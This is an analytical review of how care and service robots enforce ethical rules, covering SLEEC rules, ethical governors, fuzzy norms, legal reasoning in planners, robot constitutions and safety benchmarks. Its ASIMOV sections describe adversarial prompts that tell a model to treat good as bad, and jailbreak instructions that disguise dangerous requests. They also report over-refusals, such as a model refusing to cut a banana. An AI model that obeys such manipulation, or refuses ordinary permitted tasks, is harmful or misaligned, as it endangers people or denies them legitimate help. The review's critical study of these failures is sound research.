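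Another approach, used by SLEEC rules, leaves the planner unchanged and puts the person's state into the conditions of separate rules. Both approaches normally treat a condition as true or false. The third approach gives the condition a probability, so that the planner can weigh each action's outcomes both if the person is confused and if she is not.

### How a SLEEC rule sets priorities

The "unless" clauses that follow a SLEEC rule's default response are listed in order of priority. On the usual reading, the last one that holds determines the robot's response. The designer therefore doesn't have to state separately which rule is stronger, as they would in defeasible logic.

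The rule that De Sanctis and colleagues use as their main example applies during exercise sessions.

| Clause | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless 1 | She did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage her |
| Unless 2 | The robot has already encouraged her | Ask her on the touchscreen how to proceed |
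| Unless 3 | The exercises have caused physical problems | Tell her the session is suspended and alert a nurse |

Suppose a patient stops after six of her ten squats. The robot encourages her, and if she still doesn't continue, it asks whether she would like a longer rest or some water. If it then detects that her knee hurts, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. Under this rule, the robot first promotes exercise, then gives more weight to her wishes if encouragement fails, and puts her safety first if it detects pain.

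The program that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote is stricter than the usual reading. With conditions $C_0, C_1, \dots$ in order, it gives response $i$ only when

$$C_0\wedge C_1\wedge\dots\wedge C_i\wedge\neg C_{i+1}.$$

A later clause therefore counts only if every earlier condition also holds. The two readings differ for some patients who have stopped exercising.

| Patient's situation | Last true "unless" wins | All earlier conditions must hold |
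|---|---|---|
| Finished her repetitions, no pain | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| Finished her repetitions, in pain | Suspend and alert nurse | Next exercise |
| Stopped early, not yet encouraged, in pain | Suspend and alert nurse | Encourage |
| Stopped early, already encouraged, in pain | Suspend and alert nurse | Suspend and alert nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues want the robot to encourage the patient before checking for physical problems, so that it doesn't interrupt the session unnecessarily and can distinguish a lack of motivation from an injury. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules. If a patient has chest pain after finishing her squats, the main program therefore has to stop the session.

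The mealtime rule has a similar gap, which looks less deliberate. By default, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to come and eat. The "unless" clauses cover a patient who is asleep, then one in REM (dreaming) sleep, and finally one at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, for whom the robot should alert the nurse. Under the strict reading, the last clause can apply only to a patient in REM sleep, so one who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. A designer can prevent this by having the robot check the clauses from last to first, or by giving each serious danger its own rule.

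### Enforcing SLEEC rules while the robot works

De Sanctis and colleagues' *runtime enforcer* applies the rules in four steps:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, for example by comparing the number of squats with the number expected.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs a formal model of all the rules and lists the responses they require.
3. An executor translates each response into tasks the robot can perform.
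4. The robot's own control software carries out these tasks ahead of whatever it had planned.

Unlike the ethical governor for armed aircraft, this system can start an action that the planner never proposed. Staff can also upload a new set of rules while the robot is running.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on 750 cases with random values for the conditions. A small wheeled robot supplied the simulated conditions over Wi-Fi, and a separate workstation ran the enforcer. Its response matched the expected one in every case. But the expected responses were based on the same reading of the rules that the enforcer used, so the test shows only that the enforcer applies the rules as written, and it could not have revealed the gap in the mealtime rule.

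The enforcer added an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds, with a range of 63 to 104. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent passing data between programs. In another 5,500 cases with invented rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of up to about 300 clauses, and the nine rehabilitation rules have only 23. The average delay is negligible for a robot about to offer someone a drink of water, but would be far too long for one trying to keep its balance.

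The team also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. The robot displayed an exercise and, when the conditions required it, asked the user how to proceed. This prototype did not implement time limits such as the one-minute rest. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the rule set in interviews and suggested changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. No patients or nurses took part.

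### Emotions and degrees of distress

The exercise rule relies mostly on things a robot can count or ask about. Emotions are harder to detect, and they come in degrees. In *Good Things Come in Trees*, Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a policy for a home robot that fetches objects on request. The policy uses a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of checks and actions that the robot works through in a fixed order.

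Suppose someone asks for a kitchen knife. The robot first looks up what that person requested before, because a dangerous object starts a 30-minute cool-down period and a "mind-altering" one, such as alcohol or a medicine with overdose potential, starts a four-hour one. During a cool-down, the robot refuses some requests and checks others more carefully. It then places the person's emotion on a chart of pleasantness and intensity. In the red zone, which mostly represents extreme anger, it refuses dangerous objects to nearly everyone. In the orange zone, which includes deep sadness, it adds checks to reduce the risk of suicide. In the yellow zone, which covers milder bad moods, the checks are looser. Finally, the robot considers the person's age, whether the object belongs to someone else, and what the object is for. It might ask about the purpose and check that the person is in the kitchen.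 It hands over the knife only if the request passes every check.

Tuttösí and colleagues justify this caution by saying that users who are refused can fetch the object themselves. That is true of many people, but not of a resident who can't walk, who needs the robot most. If she is in severe pain and the software misclassifies her expression as anger, the robot may refuse her a painkiller. Tuttösí and colleagues present a design and suggest ways to test it, but report no tests.

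With a fixed boundary between zones, the robot also responds differently to two nearly identical moods that fall on opposite sides of it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a user asks the robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed. If she is undressed, it should refuse unless she is highly distressed.

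The user decides what counts as dressed. In the example, a shirt scores 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8, and her threshold is 0.8. She therefore counts as dressed in a shirt and trousers, which total 0.9, or in a nightgown alone, which exactly meets the threshold.

For distress, the program takes her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and measures how well they fit labels such as "high". Each fuzzy rule combines four labels and gives a distress level $D_i$ of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). The rule's weight $w_i$ is the weakest of its four matches, and the overall score is the weighted average:

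$$D^*=\frac{\sum_i w_iD_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the worked example, the robot opens the curtains because the score of 0.635 is above the threshold of 0.6. Assadi and Inverardi chose that threshold on the grounds that high distress outweighs medium distress above it. But if only medium and high rules apply, their weights are equal at a score of 0.65, and at 0.635 the medium rules still have 55% of the weight. A threshold of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed, so the decision still depends on a sharp cut-off that somebody has to choose. Assadi and Inverardi give only this worked example and no tests.

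A distress score of 0.635 measures how distressed the user is, not how likely she is to be distressed. Fuzzy logic works well when the robot is certain that she is moderately upset. If it can't tell whether she is terrified or just out of breath from climbing the stairs, probability is the better tool. A robot would often need both.

### Intervening between a patient and a caregiver

Sometimes the robot has to respond to how two people are treating each other. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a person's face so that caregivers misread what they feel. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* adapts the ethical governor for armed aircraft to therapy sessions, to protect the dignity of both people. The new governor produces an action instead of a permission to fire.

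Four rules prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and being too quiet or withdrawn, and two require staying in the session and keeping everyone safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes and checks whether they later exceed it by a set amount for long enough. If so, it might turn its head towards the patient and say "Let's calm down now." If several rules apply, safety comes first. The robot also records which interventions failed so that it doesn't repeat them.

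Five of the six rules depend only on the patient's behavior. A caregiver who shouts or talks over the patient breaks no rule unless the situation becomes unsafe, which is odd for a system meant to protect patients' dignity. Parkinson's often makes people speak softly, so the robot could also mistake a symptom for reluctance to talk. A Parkinson's specialist who reviewed the rules warned that the interventions must not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin changed them in response.

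The project page *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes a later study in which the team programmed a humanoid robot with the governor, filmed it intervening in staged situations, and interviewed people aged 60 or older about the videos. This is the only system compared here that was evaluated by people from the group the robot is meant to help. But they watched the robot interrupt other people, and they might feel differently if it told them to calm down.

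### Bending a rule for someone's welfare

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) presents a governor that may break a rule for a person's benefit when no written exception covers the case. The three most similar cases in its database, each with an expert's opinion, must support breaking the rule. Breaking it must also fit the robot's "character", a set of numbers for the weight it gives to the resident's wellbeing, the resident's autonomy and its own availability.

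In the simulation, a robot followed a resident around her home. She told it not to follow her into the bathroom, where she spent 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The robot could stay outside, go in or go to its charger. When she never came out, a robot that strictly followed its rules stayed outside indefinitely, and one that maximised a total score went in only after a long wait. The rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes.

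In another run the resident was fine and took 20 minutes, and the rule-bending robot also went in. If the lengths of her visits follow a bell curve, about one in six lasts more than 15 minutes, so a resident who uses the bathroom six times a day could expect nearly one needless intrusion a day. At 15 minutes the robot can't tell a fall from a long bath. It could find out by knocking, but that wasn't one of its three actions.

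The study covered five simulated cases. One experienced care practitioner checked the database, and no residents took part.

### A resident refuses her medicine

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) applied the same kind of governor to a case where a resident says she will take her medicine and then doesn't. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose for a care worker to review later, or alert the care worker immediately. They simulated four robot characters with different priorities, and varied the medicine's importance and the number of doses she had already missed.

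For a vital medicine such as insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the patient broke her word. For a painkiller, their responses differed. When she had missed no earlier doses, two of the three robots that favoured autonomy reminded her twice more and then recorded the missed dose, while the third, which avoided risk, kept reminding her. The robot that favoured wellbeing alerted the care worker after she had broken her word twice. When she had already missed two doses, the robot with the most moderate character also kept reminding her, because recording the missed dose conflicted with the value it placed on her wellbeing and alerting someone conflicted with the value it placed on her autonomy. One of the two ethicists who rated the results found this unacceptable.

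The simulation doesn't model confusion in the resident. It credits the robot for recording a missed dose, assuming she meant to skip it, and treats reporting her as equal to disobeying her. Both assumptions are doubtful if she doesn't understand what she is refusing.

Suppose, then, that a resident refuses a tablet and the robot is 70% confident that she is too confused to make this decision. The following costs and probabilities are invented:

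- If she is confused, missing the dose costs 2 for a painkiller and 10 for a heart medicine. If she is clear-headed, it costs nothing, because the choice is hers.
- Calling a nurse costs 1 if she is confused, for the nurse's time, and 3 if she is clear-headed, because the call also challenges a decision she was entitled to make.
- A second reminder gets a confused resident to take the tablet three times in ten, and it costs 1 in annoyance if she is clear-headed.
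- Asking her what the tablet is for costs 0.2. She gives a muddled answer 80% of the time if she is confused and 10% of the time if she isn't.

Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.40 for the painkiller, and calling a nurse has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.60.

| Robot's action | Painkiller | Heart medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and record the refusal | 1.40 | 7.00 |
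| Remind her again | 1.28 | 5.20 |
| Ask, then wait or call | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| Call a nurse now | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Asking is best for the painkiller because the answer changes what the robot does next. A muddled answer raises the probability that she is confused from 70% to 95%, and a clear one lowers it to 34%. With these penalties, calling a nurse is better than waiting if the probability is above 75%, so the robot calls after a muddled answer and accepts the refusal after a clear one. For the heart medicine, the threshold is 25%, so the robot would call whatever she answered. It should therefore call straight away and talk to her while the nurse is on the way.

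Reminding looks better in the table than it should because the calculation counts it as a success whenever she takes the tablet. But if she is too confused to refuse, she can't agree either. If we don't count taking the tablet as a success, reminding her about the painkiller has a cost of 1.70 and becomes the worst choice.

A SLEEC rule with the clause "unless the resident is confused" would need a single threshold. At 80%, the robot would accept both refusals without calling anyone, and at 60% it would call a nurse about both. The designer could instead set a separate threshold for each medicine. All four actions let her decide whether to take the tablet. Forcing it on her or hiding it in her food should remain prohibited however confident the robot is.

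### Wrong inferences, paternalism and surveillance

The 70% estimate may be wrong. A resident who is hard of hearing, exhausted or speaking her second language can seem confused. The usual solution is for the robot to choose actions that do little damage if it has misjudged her, and this partly works in the example. For the heart medicine, calling a nurse is better than waiting at any probability above 25%, so the estimate can be far off without changing the decision. For the painkiller, the robot can ask. This approach works less well when the robot makes the same mistake about the same person every time. For example, it might call a nurse every day for a woman whose speech is slurred after a stroke. Staff need to be able to correct the robot's belief about her as well as cancel each call.

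A robot that overrides people for their own good is also paternalistic, even when it has correctly identified their condition. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge this by marking their snack rule as reducing the patient's dignity and autonomy for the sake of her diet. A further problem with the rule-bending governors is that whoever sets up the robot chooses how much weight it gives to autonomy. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that each care facility could adjust the robot to its own ethical requirements, which would let the facility decide how much a resident's refusal counts.

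One reply is to let residents set these values themselves, as Assadi and Inverardi's user does for her clothes. While she is clear-headed, a resident could tell the robot to call a nurse whenever she refuses her heart tablets, but to leave her alone if she refuses painkillers. If she later became confused and objected to the call, people could still disagree about which of her wishes should count, but the nurse would know what she had asked for earlier.

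These rules also require monitoring the person. The rehabilitation robot uses a camera and a smartwatch that tracks heart rate, activity and glucose, and its mealtime rule requires data on the patient's stage of sleep. Shim and Arkin's mediator listens to everything a patient says in therapy. The robot in the bathroom simulation follows the resident around her home to record her daily activities and uses her medical history.

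Designers can reduce the intrusion by limiting where the data goes. De Sanctis and colleagues' smartwatch sends its readings only to the robot. The robot could then pass on conclusions such as "blood sugar low" without the measurements, but a nurse who sees only the conclusion can't easily tell when it is wrong.

Avoiding the need for the data is often better. A robot can ask a patient whether her knee hurts instead of using an extra sensor, and it can knock on a bathroom door without knowing her medical history. A designer can also consider how much worse each rule would be without a given measurement. Glucose readings may prevent an emergency, so many patients would probably accept them. Tracking a patient's sleep stages so that a robot won't wake her from a dream is much harder to justify.

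## Turning a written rule into a check the planner can run

A rule about low blood sugar is fairly easy to program, because a glucose sensor gives a number and a doctor can say which numbers are too low. "Do not enter the bathroom" is harder, because no sensor directly detects that the robot is in a bathroom. Software has to infer this from camera images, laser distances and a map, and an engineer has to define "in the bathroom" in measurable terms.

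Every planner that follows written rules depends on translating sensor data into facts and the words of each rule into a measurable condition. If the robot gets the facts wrong, it applies the rule to a situation that doesn't exist. Translating the words is a different kind of problem, because several measurable conditions can be equally faithful to the same sentence.

### One sentence, sixteen conditions

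To program the bathroom rule, the engineer has to settle at least four points:

- The rule could cover only the robot's centre, or every part of it, including an outstretched arm.
- The robot could check its position at the end of each move, or throughout the move.
- The bathroom could begin at the outer side of the door frame, or at the inner side.
- The rule could forbid only crossing the threshold, or also staying inside when a resident walks in.

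Two options on each point give 2⁴ = 16 possible conditions, which can produce different results in ordinary situations. Suppose a robot 60 cm long stops with its front 20 cm past the threshold to hold out a towel. Its centre is still 10 cm outside, so it has complied if the condition tests the robot's centre, but broken the rule if the condition tests any part of the robot. All 16 conditions may miss what the resident cares about. If she objects to being seen, the camera's direction matters more than the robot's position.

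### A robot arm with a forbidden square

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured the effect of both translations on a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The centre cell is normally forbidden, so the arm must push the cube around it. Each agent attempted 400 episodes, made up of eight such tasks with 50 variations each.

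The planner receives a camera image and the arm's joint readings, but not the cube's position. A *learned world model*, a neural network trained to predict what follows an action, forecasts the result of each possible push in an internal representation. Small networks called probes then extract the cube's predicted position from that representation. The planner builds a tree of candidate plans up to three pushes long, carries out the first push of the best one, and repeats the process.

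The laws are written in defeasible deontic logic. When a sign in the scene turns yellow, the cube must first visit a check-in cell. If it has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the centre becomes permitted. If it hasn't, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. If the cube is in the centre without permission, it also has a contrary-to-duty obligation to move to the nearest legal cell.

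Three agents use this equipment and differ only in how they treat the law. The first ignores it and chooses the plan that ends closest to the goal. The second, the obedient agent, discards every push predicted to have an illegal result. The third adds 6.7 cm, half a cell's width, to a plan's remaining distance for each violation, so a violation is worthwhile only if it brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal.

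The obedient agent complied with the law in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as the agent that ignored it. It completed the task in 66.2% of episodes, compared with 99.8% for the other agent. Many of the obedient agent's failures resulted from accidental violations, which turned the sign red and froze its arm, rather than from the longer route. The difference in task success therefore doesn't show how much obeying the law hinders the task.

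Most of those accidents came from perception. When Waldner and colleagues gave the same agent the cube's true position from the simulator, compliance rose to 93%. The combined error of the world model and probe averaged 3.1 cm, and in the worst 1% of pushes it was at least 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell. A cube in the middle of a cell next to the forbidden one has only 2.15 cm to spare on that side, so even an average error can put it in the forbidden cell.

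Adding a safety margin, by having the planner treat the cube as 4 cm larger than it was, recovered most of the loss. Compliance rose to 88.7%, and task success rose too. The cube and a 4 cm gap already take up 13 of the 13.3 cm between the forbidden cell and the edge of the grid, so a 5 cm margin would leave no legal way around the forbidden cell if the whole cube has to stay on the grid. The margin also doesn't protect against the rare errors of 19 cm.

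### Duties triggered by mistake

Perception errors can also make the robot believe it has broken a rule when it hasn't. The obedient agent's duty to leave the centre was triggered 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. For the agent that assigned penalties to violations, this happened in 57 of 141 cases. Each time, the agent interrupted its task to repair a violation that had not happened, and the compliance figures leave this out. A care robot with the same fault would tell staff it had entered a bathroom when it was in the corridor.

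The repair duty was useful when the perception was right. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a law partway through each episode that required the cube to return to its starting cell, and they cancelled any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre when the law changed in 152 of the 400 episodes, and in most of these it had been there legally until then. The arm moved it to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152, and 329 of the 400 episodes ended with the cube back at the start. The obedient agent also used permissions. It moved the cube into the centre on 53.5% of the decisions where it could have when the centre was permitted, and on 7.4% when it was forbidden.

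### Scoring the same episodes four ways

Waldner and colleagues then rescored compliance with the centre-cell law alone in four ways. They checked either the cube's centre or its whole footprint, either along its full path or only where it came to rest.

| Agent | Centre, at rest | Centre, full path | Footprint, at rest | Footprint, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |
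| Obeys the law | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| Prices violations | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |

The obedient agent's compliance is 97.8% under the most lenient condition and 65.5% under the strictest, for the same cube movements. Two manufacturers could therefore measure the same robot's compliance with "do not enter" and publish very different figures. These figures come from rescoring existing episodes, so they don't show how the arm would have moved if it had planned with a different condition.

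Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the measurement its drafters intended. For the bathroom, the care home would write that no part of the robot may cross the inner side of the door frame at any time, and an inspector could test that. Waldner and colleagues also log every legal decision with the rule and the facts behind it, so an engineer can later tell a perception error from a reasoning error.

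The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds, so removing the legal reasoning would barely have made the arm faster. The tests all took place in simulation, with a cube that couldn't rotate and a sign that changed colour according to the cube's true position, so a physical arm would probably make more mistakes.

### Rules drafted by a language model

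Waldner and colleagues wrote their laws in logic by hand. Few care homes employ anyone who could do that, and a principle such as "respect privacy" would need many separate rules. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, built a prototype in which a large language model writes the first draft and a person corrects it:

1. The user supplies a formal description of the planning problem, any assumptions, and principles such as beneficence or privacy.
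2. The language model drafts rules for that problem in plain English and explains each one.
3. The user adds, deletes and edits rules, and rates the importance of the ethical features in each, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5.
4. The language model turns the rules into planning code, which the user checks against the English version.
5. A conventional planner produces one plan with the rules and one without, and the user compares them.

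Having a person in the loop makes sense because the same principle can support different actions. In one example, a passenger's urgent need for a hospital may justify an unauthorised short cut, but a leisure trip doesn't.

In an earlier evaluation of the method with one open language model, code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time, and the drafted rules scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. A similarity score is a weak test of a rule, because a draft can closely resemble the intended rule but lack an important exception. The user has to catch such gaps, and checking the code requires knowledge of a planning language, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge most of the intended users won't have.

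Comparing plans in the last step is probably the most useful safeguard for someone who can't read the code. A manager who may miss a mistake in a line of logic will notice if the robot's plan goes through the bathroom.

### One norm as a ban or a cost

Principles2Plan's code represents rules as costs on actions rather than as bans. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, show how much this choice matters even when everyone agrees on the measurable condition. Their simulated robot patrols the edge of a warehouse on a small grid, and its only norm is to avoid entering a cell occupied by a person.

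They programmed the norm as a ban and as a penalty within the same search method. The ban removes every occupied cell from the search, while the penalty adds a fixed number of moves to the length of any route through an occupied cell. They tried both in an easy scenario, where a short detour avoids everyone, and in a dilemma, where the detour makes the patrol too long, for example 30 moves when the robot is allowed only 29.

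| Form of the norm | Easy scenario | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Goes round people, completes patrol | Doesn't move, fails patrol |
| Low cost (2 in the easy scenario, 5 in the dilemma) | Disturbs people, completes patrol | Disturbs people, completes patrol |
| High cost (9) | Goes round people, completes patrol | Disturbs people, completes patrol |

Only the high penalty gives the behaviour most people would probably want in both scenarios. The low penalty makes the robot push past people when it has plenty of time, and in the dilemma the ban stops it from patrolling at all. Jones and Wray therefore added a second check of the plan. If the ban leaves no workable route, the robot may disturb one person, and then one more if that isn't enough. If a robot with a low penalty plans to disturb someone, it checks whether it has moves to spare, and if so it raises the penalty and plans again.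 With these additions, the ban and the low penalty led to the same results as the high penalty. In the dilemma, the ban with the second check also needed less computation, with 3,913 decisions by the robot's program against 14,654 for the high penalty.

The additions make sense only because the patrol matters more than the courtesy. If the norm protected people in a bathroom, "one more person" would be the wrong way to relax it. Whoever turns the sentence into code therefore needs to know what counts as a breach and how serious it is.

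### Norms inferred from operation logs

Some norms are unwritten. People who steer robots along a pavement keep a distance from pedestrians, but few could say how many centimetres. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) infers such distances from recordings of robots and cars in operation.

The difficulty is that the recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, and a program can't learn where a limit lies from good examples alone. Nukapotula and colleagues create bad examples by altering the good ones, for instance by making the robot go faster or pass closer to people. They specify which direction is worse, but not how much is too much. A search program then proposes formulas and keeps those with the best scores. The score uses the margin $\rho$ by which a recording satisfies a formula. A robot that never came closer than 0.60 m satisfies "clearance at least 0.48 m" by 0.12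 m. The program looks for the formula $\Phi$ that maximises

$$\underbrace{\text{average } \rho \text{ on good examples}}_{\text{should be high}}-\lambda_1\,\underbrace{\text{average } \max(0,\rho)\text{ on bad examples}}_{\text{should be zero}}-\lambda_2\,\text{complexity}(\Phi),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

The program analysed recordings of people steering robots on pavements and found 17 conditions that should always hold. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 m. Another requires 0.6 m unless at least three people are nearby, which suggests the operators accepted smaller gaps in a crowd. The program also recovered rules from driving recordings, such as stopping at red lights. The engineer doesn't have to choose these thresholds, and they hardly depended on how strongly the researchers had altered the bad examples.

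Nukapotula and colleagues used the formulas as a shield that replaces a risky action with a safer one. In a driving simulator, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and the overall driving score rose slightly. In 1,839 simulated indoor trips per condition, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation program and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another. The share that reached the goal barely changed.

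The pavement formula is still a rough guide to when something is wrong. It flagged 52% of simulated contacts with people and 22% of harmless periods. It also rejected 22% of the human-steered recordings it was learned from. The shield probably works better than these figures suggest because it acts only when someone is close by. On a physical robot, Nukapotula and colleagues replaced the learned formula with a 1 m clearance limit, so the formula's performance outside simulation is unknown.

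The program also learns little about norms that none of the altered examples break. When Nukapotula and colleagues left out all the examples of bad behaviour in crowds, the formula kept only 4% of the detection those examples had provided. More fundamentally, recordings show what operators did, which may differ from what they should have done. A clearance of 0.48 m may be normal on a busy pavement but still frighten a resident with a walking frame. A care home would need recordings from its own corridors, and someone would have to decide which staff drive the robot well enough to learn from.

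### Robot constitutions

A language model can also apply a rule written in ordinary English, without translating it into code or a formula. A *robot constitution* is a list of such rules that the model receives with each request. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a way to generate constitutions automatically. A model takes an ordinary photograph from a robot and suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator draws the altered scene. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for that scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.

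Rules based on single scenes tend to be too specific, so Sermanet and colleagues added an amendment process. A model generates a case in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For Asimov's ban on injuring people, a case about life-saving surgery led to an amendment about minimising harm.

They tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark of scenes and instructions that human raters have labelled. The model must determine whether an instruction violates the constitution or, if it has none, whether the instruction is undesirable. In the adversarial version, the prompt also includes an instruction to treat good as bad while still following any constitution provided. The table gives the share of answers that matched the human labels.

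| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good person" text after one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction after two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

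The constitution of nearly 300,000 characters had the best average across the normal and adversarial versions, at 84.3%. Most of its advantage came from the adversarial version. In the normal version, it scored only four points higher than having no constitution, and a text of 929 characters did slightly better. Detailed rules therefore seem most valuable when someone has corrupted the model's own judgment. Amending the rules didn't always help, since Asimov's laws scored worse after ten rounds of amendment. These results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and a current model might need the rules less.

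A model given a constitution performs both translations itself for each request. This lets it apply common sense to cases the drafters never considered, but nobody fixes the measurable condition in advance. In a live demonstration, the model did not allow someone to cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg under a rule against harming living things, which Sermanet and colleagues regard as a moral question on which people disagree. One of their constitutions includes a rule to respect the privacy of others. A robot with that rule would have to decide whether it may enter a bathroom when the door is half open, and its decision might vary from day to day.

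### Judging a scene and acting in it

ASIMOV tests whether a model can judge an instruction already put into words. A working robot has to notice the danger itself, choose a response and act in time. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgments don't adequately assess these abilities, and offers 1,092 tasks based on single moments and 540 that extend over time.

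In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested several of the steps separately with a second version of ASIMOV. They based its scenarios on American hospital reports, such as one about a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. They also gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum lift of 20 kg, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle.

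| Task | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Say how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Say how severe the likeliest injury would be after the action | 66% correct at best |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
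| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Limits broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were good at recognising danger in a written description and much worse at the tasks closer to action. They also recognised fewer risks in videos than in text, with scores falling 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse still. Even pointing at an object in a picture is far easier than picking it up next to a child, so a good score on written scenarios is weak evidence of how a robot will behave in a corridor.

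Jindal and colleagues improved the pointing results by training a robotics model to list every object and check each one against the limit before answering. After training on 200 examples, it broke the limits less often than any of the major models they compared it with.

Google DeepMind has since moved its tests closer to action. In July 2026 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot refuses a risky action or asks a person for help when it should, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*. In November it added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of instructions that disguise dangerous requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that a system supervised by the language model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, against 82% for the previous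 system. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both report a large improvement, but the figures are the company's own, and resisting a bad instruction is still a judgment. If every instruction in the set is unsafe, a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

Physical trials are rarer, and their results are less reassuring. In tests by the company Robocurve, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images, according to the Știrile ProTV article *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. DeepMind reports that with its newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Infobae's report of these figures gives no starting rate, so if 43% is a relative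 increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 86% or from 10% to 14%.

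## Reaching a moral verdict in time

A robot can judge a scene correctly and still act too late. Software runs in *real time* if it finishes every decision by its deadline, which is different from being fast on average. Suppose the care robot has to choose a move every 0.5 seconds. One program takes 0.1 seconds on most decisions but 0.9 seconds on one in a hundred, so it misses a deadline about every 50 seconds. Another program always takes 0.4 seconds and meets every deadline, although its average time is nearly four times as long.

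Decisions also tend to take longer when delay is more dangerous. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) describes a planner for cars in which the time needed to map the risks depends partly on the number of vehicles nearby. A care robot would likewise have the most to calculate in a crowded corridor, where a late decision is most likely to hurt someone.

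Even a robot that meets every deadline can take a full second to react. If a resident steps out just after the robot has read its sensors, the robot doesn't take her into account until its next decision, half a second later. At 1 metre a second, the robot travels a metre before it responds.

A planner can allow for its computing time by predicting where the robot will be when the calculation ends, but it needs a good estimate of that time. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested a car that was overtaking when the vehicle in front suddenly braked. The car clipped the other vehicle when its controller ignored computing time, and also hit it when the controller always assumed the upper limit of 0.2 seconds, because it then reacted too slowly.

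### Thirty moves and time for twenty-five

Suppose the robot judges each possible move by simulating it, as Winfield's e-pucks did, and each simulation takes 20 milliseconds. It can judge at most 25 moves in 0.5 seconds, or 22 if reading the sensors and starting the motors takes 60 milliseconds of that time.

The robot is carrying tea along a corridor when a resident with a walking frame comes out of her room. It has 30 possible moves, and simulating all of them 5 seconds ahead would take 0.6 seconds. The simulations would show that 27 of the moves, including stopping, end with her walking into the robot. Passing on her right catches her frame, which is less harmful. Passing on her left avoids her, but 4.8 seconds later the robot hits a man coming round the corner. Backing into an alcove harms nobody but makes the tea late. The robot has only 0.5 seconds to choose, so the designer has to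 make it decide faster.

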